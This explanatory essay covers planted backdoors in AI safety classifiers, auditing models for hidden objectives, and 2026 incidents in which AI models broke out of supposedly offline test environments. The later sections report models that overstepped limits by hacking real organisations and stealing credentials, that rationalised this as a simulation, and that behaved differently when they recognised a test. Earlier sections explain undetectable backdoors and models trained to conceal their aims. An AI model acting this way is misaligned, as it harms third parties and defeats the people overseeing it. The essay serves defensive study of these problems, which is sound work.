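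The black-box result applies to any classifier and relies on digital signatures. In a signature scheme, anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce one. A sabotaged guard could behave normally except when part of a request is a valid signature on the rest. Only the maker, who holds the private key, can produce such requests.

This has several unpleasant consequences for an assessor:

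- The guard's measured accuracy doesn't change, because ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature.
- Skilled attackers do no better than random testing. Without the key, no efficient method can find a single input on which the sabotaged guard differs from the original, even if the attacker has the guard's code.
- Catching the maker in the act doesn't close the backdoor. Someone who has seen many triggered inputs still cannot make a new one, so blocking the known triggers leaves the rest available.

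An assessor who can read the code might still notice that it checks signatures, because the construction does not hide this. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption, so an assessor cannot reasonably count on it being false.

### A billion random tests

Suppose that a guard's backdoor responds to one input in 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38. The chance that a billion random tests include a trigger is about

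10^9 / (3.4 × 10^38) ≈ 3 × 10^−30.

Running a billion tests every second since the Big Bang would have given about one chance in 800 billion of finding a trigger.

The formula that nuclear engineers use for tests without a failure is still correct here. After a billion clean tests on random inputs, an assessor can be 95% confident that the guard fails on no more than 3 random inputs in a billion. The actual rate is about 10^30 times lower. But the maker uses the key to make inputs, and the guard fails on all of those.

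Passing the tests is also no evidence that the maker is honest. If an assessor initially puts the chance that the guard has such a backdoor at 1%, a billion clean tests leave it at 1%, because the guard would almost certainly pass them with or without the backdoor.

### When the assessor can read every weight

The white-box result hides the flaw more thoroughly but applies only to networks with one hidden layer of randomly chosen features, where training adjusts only the final layer that combines them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove it for two such designs. The dishonest maker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even an assessor who sees the network, the data and those random numbers cannot tell a sabotaged network from an honestly made one.

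The proof for one design assumes that certain lattice problems, which concern grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Newer encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers rely on related problems. The proof for the other design assumes that a planted pattern in otherwise random data is hard to find.

Unlike the signature version, these backdoors can be copied. The maker activates one by adding the same secret pattern to any input, so someone who sees a triggered input beside the original can subtract one from the other to recover the pattern and use the backdoor too. Whether a backdoor can be both white-box undetectable and protected against copying was left open.

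Developers also don't build modern filters this way. They adjust all the layers over many rounds of training, and the white-box proof does not cover networks trained like that. The proof is a proof of concept and isn't evidence that every purchased filter could hide a perfect backdoor. But unless its assumptions are wrong, it rules out an inspection method that works on every kind of network.

The result also limits what verifiers can do. If a training method produces networks that are robust at every input, and a backdoor for that method is undetectable, then no fast test can distinguish a sabotaged network from a robust one, even though every input to the sabotaged network has a nearby version that fools it. A fast verifier that could confirm the robustness of every honest network would be such a test, so it cannot exist. Slow verifiers, or ones that succeed only on some networks, remain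 possible.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces methods that make a network safe without determining whether it was sabotaged. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes any germs without your having to detect them first.

The idea comes from older work on programs that correct their own mistakes. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To add 37 and 45, the user can pick a random number such as 20 and ask the program for 37 + 20 and 45 − 20. The user then asks it to add the answers, 57 and 25, which gives 82. The chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error increasingly unlikely, and the user never has to ask the program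 for 37 + 45 directly.

A saboteur could defeat this simple version by corrupting every sum that involves 37. The methods in the paper therefore choose questions that are related to one another but each completely random on its own. A flaw that affects only a small share of inputs is then unlikely to affect any of the questions.

Suppose, for example, that the correct score is close to a linear function of the inputs and the user doesn't trust the guard's answer at a point x. The method picks two random points on a straight line through x and asks the guard for their scores. If the scores are 14 at distance 4 and 16 at distance 6, the line through them gives 10 at x. The method repeats this with other lines and takes the median. The guard's own answer at x doesn't affect the result.

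This method needs no new labelled data, and the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of inputs, whereas training a new linear model would need data at least in proportion to the number of inputs. The method also works on a guard whose weights are secret, because it only sends inputs and reads answers.

Correcting the scores reduces their accuracy, because extrapolating from distant points magnifies small errors. With n inputs, the basic guarantee requires the original scores to be about 20n times as accurate as the corrected ones, or 20,000 times for a guard with 1,000 inputs. An improved version reduces this loss if the noise in the true labels is benign. For polynomials of degree d, the loss grows roughly as (nd²)^d, which is more than 700 billion for 1,000 inputs and degree 3.

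Other methods in the paper produce an entire clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time. They work when the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern, such as a shallow decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions).

All these guarantees depend on an assumption about the task rather than the maker's honesty. This is an advantage because a saboteur controls the guard but not the facts it judges. The guarantees also require the guard to be accurate on average, which the user can check by testing a modest random sample. But nobody has reason to believe that the line between harmless and dangerous text is close to a low-degree polynomial or a shallow decision tree, so the methods suit a sensor or a simple scoring rule much better than a text filter.

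The 2022 paper suggests a related remedy of adding random noise to each input and averaging the guard's answers. This works if the noise is much larger than the change the saboteur makes to an input. But a saboteur who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that still works, and adding more noise eventually makes the guard useless on honest inputs.

### Checking each input as it arrives

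An operator doesn't have to decide in advance whether a guard is sabotaged, as long as something recognises the trigger when it appears. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses an original function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
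3. The attacker chooses a sabotaged function f* that gives a different answer from f at x*, but differs from f on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input, or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can see the function's complete description. With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of being right is about 1 − VC × ε, ignoring a constant factor, where ε is the fraction of answers the sabotage changes. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. If VC is 1,000 and the sabotage changes one answer in ten million, the defender errs about once in 10,000 games, again ignoring the constant.

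The defender wins by making many imperfect copies of the suspect function. To make each copy, they run the suspect function on a small random sample of inputs and learn a new function from the outputs. They then run every copy on the input in question and take a majority vote. The sabotaged outputs are so rare that most samples contain none, so most copies give the output that f would have given. If the suspect function's output differs from the majority output, the defender rejects the input.

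Rare triggers, which made random testing hopeless, therefore make this defence easier in principle. The obstacle is computing time, though the method is fast whenever the functions are easy to learn from examples. Some classes also have faster defences that need no learning. In a decision tree, for instance, the defender can reject inputs that lead to an unusually long chain of questions. But for circuits in general, a class broad enough to include any program of practical size, the paper proves that no efficient defence exists if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The attacker can scramble such a circuit so thoroughly that reading it doesn't reveal the exception.

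A trained filter lies somewhere between these extremes, but the theorems don't establish where. The positive results also require the trigger to be chosen at random. A real saboteur would choose it deliberately, and the paper shows that this would make the saboteur's task too easy. In one of its examples, a saboteur with more freedom can leave the defender no better off than guessing, even in a very simple class of functions.

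An operator could still apply the copying method by having a suspect guard label many ordinary requests, training a new guard on those labels, and using the copy instead. The requests would almost certainly not include a trigger that depends on a secret signature, so the copy would have no examples to learn it from. The operator would have to pay for the training, and the copy would probably be worse than the original at recognising unusual attacks, which are the most important ones for a filter to catch. The copy could also inherit any planted bias that affects how the original labels ordinary requests.

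### A saboteur who controls only the labels

A saboteur's options depend on what they can access. For example, a contractor who supplies training examples has fewer options than the company that writes the weights. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves a limit on backdoors that enter a network only through the labels of its training data.

To plant such a backdoor, the attacker trains the network on examples labelled as triggers or ordinary inputs until it responds correctly to new ones. This training is a way of learning the trigger rule from examples, so a defender who has as many labelled examples can do the same and obtain a copy of the rule. If a rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the attacker's training will fail to plant it. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because it can influence the network only through the same labels.

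Kaneko also tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret key was a single position in the text, the attacker and defender succeeded together as they got more examples. When the key made the rule cryptographically hard to learn, neither did better than chance.

The defender needs the network's weights and examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor. Those examples usually become available only after someone has used the backdoor or red-teamers have stumbled on it. The theorem is about reconstructing a known backdoor, not detecting one. It also doesn't apply if the maker can choose the random numbers or write to the weights directly, as in the 2022 constructions. Strict control over who can change the weights would therefore make sabotage easier to investigate, even if an operator could not vet every supplier of data.

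### Retraining, and guards from independent makers

Training a guard further on the operator's own data, which many operators would try, may not remove a suspected backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a maker can convert any network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answers and does not change under gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights. Most natural versions of the signature backdoor already have this resistance. An operator would probably notice if training had no effect on an entire guard, but would be less likely to notice if only the hidden part stayed fixed.

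Training a new guard from scratch removes the old maker's backdoor, unless the saboteur also planted it in the data. This is the most expensive option and requires the expertise the operator was trying to buy. An operator who hires a company only for its computers could instead demand a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training program. The company would have to do considerably more work than training alone requires. The operator would also have to supply the random numbers used in training or verify their source, because a backdoor can be planted through them alone. If the company also chooses the data and the method, the proof doesn't show whether those choices were honest.

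Buying guards from two unconnected makers comes closest to Wheeler's remedy. If a request must pass both guards, a saboteur at one company cannot let anything through alone. If each maker has a 1% chance of having planted a backdoor, and the two are independent, the chance that both have planted one is 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the probabilities is easier to defend for backdoors than for innocent errors, because two companies don't plant the same secret key by accident.

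Even if two guards have different developers, both developers might have adapted the same open model, bought data from the same supplier or employed the same contractor, and a saboteur there could plant a flaw in both guards. Running two guards also costs about twice as much, and each adds its own false alarms. Wheeler's method treats every disagreement as a warning, but the operator of two guards cannot. If two guards with no planted flaw disagreed on one request in a thousand, a service with ten million requests a day would have 10,000 disagreements to examine daily. Independent guards are therefore more useful for stopping a planted flaw than for discovering that one exists.

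### Auditors looking for a hidden objective

The theorems describe the best possible saboteur, but experiments can show how well investigators find flaws that someone has planted. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

In one study, researchers planted an objective in a language model rather than a backdoor in a guard. Developers often train language models using a reward model, which automatically scores their answers. The researchers trained their model on invented documents describing flaws in reward models, for example that they give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to avoid admitting this when asked. The model also exploited other flaws that it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores,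 not just a list of habits.

Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. They searched the data, tried unusual prompts, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features much as crosscoders do. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, failed.

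This result is encouraging about deeper access, but it doesn't show that teams succeeded because they could read the weights. The successful teams also had the training data, including documents about the flaws the model was exploiting, which a dishonest maker would not hand over. Four teams and one model are also very little evidence. Because the model did have a hidden objective, the game could not measure how often auditors would accuse an honest model.

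*AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing tools on a larger scale, using 56 language models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. Asking a model directly does not reveal its planted behaviour. An AI agent investigates the models with different sets of tools, so researchers can compare how much each tool helps.

The agent did best with black-box tools, especially those that use another model to generate many varied prompts. Tools for reading internal activity sometimes helped. But several tools that worked well in separate tests did not help the agent succeed, perhaps because finding a clue is easier than recognising which of many clues matters. The method used to plant the behaviour also made a large difference. Models trained on documents about a behaviour were easier to expose than models trained on examples of it, and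 further training not to confess made models even harder to expose.

Varied prompts expose these planted behaviours because ordinary questions can trigger them. A backdoor triggered only by an input with a valid cryptographic signature would not appear however many prompts the agent tried. The experiments are therefore better evidence about a careless or moderately skilled saboteur than about one who uses cryptography.

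### What deeper access adds

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outside auditors need more than the ability to send prompts. With white-box access, they can calculate which changes to an input would most affect the output, study internal activity, and retrain a copy to bring out suppressed behaviour. Casper, Ezell and colleagues also called for "outside-the-box" access to the training data, code, documentation and results of internal tests.

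For a planted flaw, this last kind may be the most valuable. In the 2022 white-box construction, an auditor who has the weights learns nothing, but one who had supplied the random numbers would have prevented the sabotage. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues note that a defender who had the original key used to build their scrambled circuit could easily detect the trigger. Records of how a guard was built can therefore reveal things that inspecting the finished guard would not, if its maker cannot falsify them.

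Makers have legitimate reasons to limit access, since stolen weights could be copied or used to prepare attacks. Casper and colleagues suggest technical, physical and legal safeguards. For instance, an auditor might run approved analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or work on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement.

The more recent *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI developers for longer and test their safety claims. It covers monitors that watch a developer's own agents, and one claim to be tested is that these monitors can be trusted. That claim needs outside scrutiny because developers often build monitors from their own internal models. Apollo Research has announced a pilot with OpenAI.

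Without such access, outsiders have to accept the maker's assessment of itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states that "risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low". Anthropic knows far more about its staff and systems than any outsider, but a dishonest company would make the same claim.

Even an auditor with every weight needs tools to interpret them, and interpretability researchers have lowered their ambitions. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" of networks towards problems where it could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, but now concentrates on work likely to help with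 safety within about 18 months.

One reason for the change is that black-box monitoring is getting harder. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text will miss more of what the model is doing. A guard that returns only a score or a verdict gives an outside reader even less to examine.

Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that tools for translating its internal activity into text are improving. Anthropic already bases some production monitors on these tools, but says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic's researchers have the weights, the training records and the cooperation of the people who built the model. If a guard's maker wants it to fail, an auditor would have to use the same tools with less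 information, on a network that the maker may have designed to be misleading.

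## Test environments wrongly believed to be cut off from the internet

In some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in 2026, the internet isolation that two companies relied on was missing, though both believed it was in place. This differs from a suspected planted flaw, where the operator has a mechanism to examine.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside company, supplied the environments. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did have access.

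On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model reached the internet and then broke into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs hit the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents, the earliest in April. Neither company had known about the internet connection. Anthropic started the review only because OpenAI had just reported that its models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

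The organisation attacked in four runs was affected most: Claude took login credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. At a security company, Claude obtained credentials and used them to reach further systems. At the third organisation, it broke into one application and stopped after concluding that the company was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by then had not noticed the intrusions.

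Anthropic's September follow-up raised the total to four incidents in seven runs. The July review had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts and had missed a set from runs that also had internet access. That set included an incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious.

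### Six runs in 141,006

The July figures work out at about 4 breaches per 100,000 runs. It would be easy to read this as the failure rate of a very good barrier, but it combines two different quantities. Let c be the share of runs in which a path to the internet was open, and let a be the share of those runs in which the model went on to break into a real system. The review measured only their product:

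c × a ≈ 0.00004.

Models attacked somebody in six of the 141,006 runs, but that rate doesn't show how often the runs were cut off from the internet. If only those six runs were connected, the barrier held in all the others, and every model that had a way out attacked somebody. If all the runs were connected, there was no barrier, and the models rarely looked for a way out. The rate is consistent with both cases and with anything in between.

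The number of connected runs would separate the two quantities, but Anthropic has not published it. The July report describes the 141,006 as runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access", and the September report doesn't give the number of connected runs either. Transcripts found in August also show that Anthropic's first list of possibly connected runs was incomplete.

The months without a noticed breach were just as uninformative. In the worst case, every run was connected and 1 in 23,500 ended in a breach. If the runs were independent, a batch of 10,000 would have about a 65% chance of containing no breach. A company with no barrier could have run 10,000 tests without an incident and concluded that its isolation worked. Like the reactor engineers' calculations, this one assumes that someone notices every breach, and here nobody had noticed any.

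Trying to connect from inside the environment gives much better evidence than quiet runs do. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the path is open. In the same worst case, 10,000 quiet runs lower that to about 7%. One failed connection attempt lowers it from 10% to about 0.6%, assuming an attempt would get through an open path 95% of the time. The attempt takes seconds, and its failure is stronger evidence because a model may never use an open path, whereas a connection attempt would nearly always get through.

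Other organisations' reassurances need the same care. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, said in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That is good news about the agents, but it is little evidence of whether METR's environments were sealed. Agents can also misbehave online when no barrier has failed. In the same month, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test for which the institute had deliberately connected it.

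### Trying the door before each run

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several, including a process for verifying that a sandbox was sealed. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

The most reliable way to check that a test environment is cut off from the internet is to have a small program inside it try to reach an outside address, and to cancel the run if the program succeeds. The program has to try from every machine the model can reach, not just the one where the model starts. In the July incidents, the open connection was on machines that Claude accessed as part of the exercise. The program should also try several kinds of traffic, since a rule that blocks web pages may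 let other requests through. Someone should occasionally run it on a connected machine to confirm that it works, since a broken program would also fail to connect.

Trying to connect to the internet from inside a test environment can reveal access that someone left open, but not flaws that a skilled attacker could exploit. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had tested and validated its sandbox before July, and that the models used previously unknown flaws. OpenAI is therefore investing in automation that uses its own models to test its isolation continuously against simulated attacks. Anthropic also asks outside testers to let the model under test try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access. Both companies need both kinds of check. Searching for unknown flaws can take weeks and is never complete, but there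 is no excuse for skipping the connection attempt.

An open network path also undermines even much stronger mechanisms. For example, the proof about PocketFlow covers only effects that pass through the verified interface, so it does not cover a forgotten network connection that bypasses that interface.

A check that a test environment is cut off from the internet soon goes out of date. Anthropic's rule requires a check before each evaluation, but an evaluation can consist of thousands of runs, and in these incidents a single run lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In one run, the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model began looking elsewhere. A check at the start would not have covered later changes. Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, makes a similar point about assessing the risk of a long task. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026)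 reports that he wants testers to reassess the model's abilities and tools after every change and decide again whether to let the task continue. OpenAI's continuous testing would come closer to this than a check before each evaluation, if it covers the environments in use.

### Setting off the alarm on purpose

If an alarm has been silent for months, the barrier may be sound or the alarm may be broken. Testers can find out by having a harmless program deliberately try to break containment, for instance by contacting an outside address they control. They then check whether the alarm goes off, whether it reaches a person, and how long the run takes to stop. They should sometimes hold the drill at night or on a weekend, when a real breach would be hardest to deal with.

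Keirstead, a security specialist quoted by The Stack, said that with proper monitoring of its sandbox, OpenAI would have known "the moment the agent broke out". OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these evaluations. It calculates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI staff must now pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks escape attempts and unexpected connections, ends the task and alerts a human.

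Both companies tested monitors by replaying the incidents through them. This shows whether a monitor would have recognised the behaviour, but not whether it is switched on in every environment or whether anyone would respond to its alert. Neither company's post describes a routine drill of the whole process, from detection to response. OpenAI's simulated attacks could serve as one if the company also checks that each attack raises an alert.

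In Anthropic's replays, its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents. This was expected because the monitors were built in response to those incidents. Claude Code's action checker would have blocked 66% of the actions in the incident at the security company and 55% in the one with several hundred rows of data. It would have blocked only 7% in the remaining July incident, perhaps because it is instructed to allow intended capture-the-flag work.

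An older monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, did worst in the case that worried Anthropic most. Claude Mythos 5 had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to judge that no real harm was occurring. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, but about half when the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results. In another incident, however, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not realised, and written down, that it was causing harm.

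Such a monitor depends partly on what the system it watches reports about itself. A record of network traffic avoids this weakness if it is kept outside the environment, on equipment the model cannot alter. A connection to a public address appears in the record regardless of what the model believed about it. Airlock's outside ledger does the same for an agent's requests. Anthropic asks its partners to monitor network activity along with the model's reasoning and actions, but its guidance does not specify where the record must be kept. OpenAI says it is getting better at collecting and monitoring security logs, but it does not specify where they must be kept either.

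### One name beside each claim

Someone has to be responsible for the claim that a test environment has no route to the internet. When two companies share an environment, each can easily assume that the other has checked. An effective remedy is to have one named person sign the claim, attach the result of the latest connection attempt, and have the authority to stop the run if that result changes.

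Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to the new practices. This makes Anthropic accountable for the whole arrangement, but its post does not specify which person signs off on each test environment.

An OpenAI team saw an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not recognize the significance of what was happening. OpenAI is now writing clearer rules on when to report a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. These rules cover the response to a warning, but someone must still be responsible for confirming that the barrier works before any warning arises.

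### Models that call their surroundings a simulation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew much of this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

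The evidence against the earlier explanation comes mainly from Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed each result the model had received during the incident, without context, to a separate copy of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly described the evidence as real about 1% of the time. The model could recognise the real internet but seldom did so while it had a task to finish.

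The researchers also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its most harmful plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model's acknowledgement that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88% of replays, but it still acted against the target in roughly 45%, about as often as before. This suggests that its behaviour was not driven by a sincere belief in the simulation, since weakening that belief should have changed how often it acted. Only an explicit statement that the address was live on the public internet stopped the plan completely, and even then the model looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

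Anthropic uses the term "biased reasoning" for cases where a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found weaker signs of this in the internal research model, which spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it wasn't. When the researchers replayed that period, the model concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise to find out how newer models would behave. The only solution lay outside the permitted targets. An automated auditor acted as the outside world and tried to bring out bad behaviour. Across 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating that they believed the environment was simulated.

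This time they were right, so their behaviour could be fairly innocent, since breaking into an imaginary company harms nobody. But Mythos 5 had used the same justification on the real internet, so the statement alone doesn't show that a newer model would have stopped if its target had been real. Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. It adds that the auditor's messages can reveal the simulation, because a language model writes the human characters' lines.

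### A test that the subject can recognise

Sizewell B's protection system responded to signals and could not treat a simulated loss of coolant differently from a real one. This is part of why 5,000 simulated accidents were good evidence about real accidents. A language model may detect that a situation is simulated and behave differently because of it.

Suppose a model takes its surroundings for a simulation in a share s of cases. Let h₁ be the rate at which it does serious harm in those cases, and h₂ the rate when it takes them to be real. Its overall rate of harm is then

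s × h₁ + (1 − s) × h₂.

A test measures this sum for the value of s that occurs in the test, and s could be very different in use. For example, suppose that Mythos 5.1 took the replay for a simulation in half of its runs. All the harm came from that half, so an overall rate of 33% would make h₁ about 66%. If the model mistook reality for a simulation in 1% of comparable real situations, it would do serious harm in about 0.7% of them. If it made the mistake 75% of the time, as the internal research model did in its replays, the figure would be about 50%. The test cannot show which figure is closer to the true rate, because a model in a simulated environment cannot mistake reality for a simulation.

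The other half of the runs would provide some reassurance, since 75 runs with no serious harm would put h₂ at no more than about 4% with 95% confidence. But the formula assumes that the environment alone determines s, when biased reasoning by the model partly determines it too. A model that cannot finish its task honestly has a reason to conclude that its environment is not real, so s may be highest where a mistake would do the most damage. Training might make this worse, because many of Anthropic's training environments really are simulations, which may have taught its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

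Recognising a test can also skew the result in the opposite direction. Anthropic warns that more capable models may notice that they are being evaluated and behave better as a result. A tester who suspects the model has recognised the test therefore doesn't know whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

More realistic tests would help, but they get harder to build as models get better at noticing unrealistic details. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 would behave like this, because Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added such exercises and expects that other gaps remain.

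An easier improvement is to stop telling models things that may be false. Anthropic now wants prompts to read "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". Under the old wording, a model that found a connection had reason to think it was fake. The new instruction still applies if the barrier fails.

A model's ability to recognise a test mostly doesn't affect checks on the barrier, because the sender's beliefs don't change whether the network carries a message to an outside address. The exception is a test in which the model itself tries to escape. A model that recognised the exercise might not try very hard, so a failed attempt is weaker evidence than it looks. An ordinary program should make the connection attempts as well, because it cannot recognise a test and hold back.

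### Outside reviews and a possible European investigation

Outsiders have so far studied the models more than the barriers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, appeared on the same day in August as OpenAI's own account. As its title indicates, it covers what the agents did and why.

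METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. The agreement, announced in September, runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended. It gives METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet.

Two other METR reviews of Anthropic show that what reviewers can see and publish depends on the terms of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the company's report alone, and describe it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic redacted nothing from their review. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers saw far more, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found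 most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. A report on the incidents would be most useful if it gave the number of runs connected to the internet, which should be of little use to a competitor.

Regulators may be able to demand such figures. The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies. Under the AI Act, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

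The Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers who doubt that the Act applies are right, it would not cover the stage at which developers deliberately run new models without their usual safeguards.
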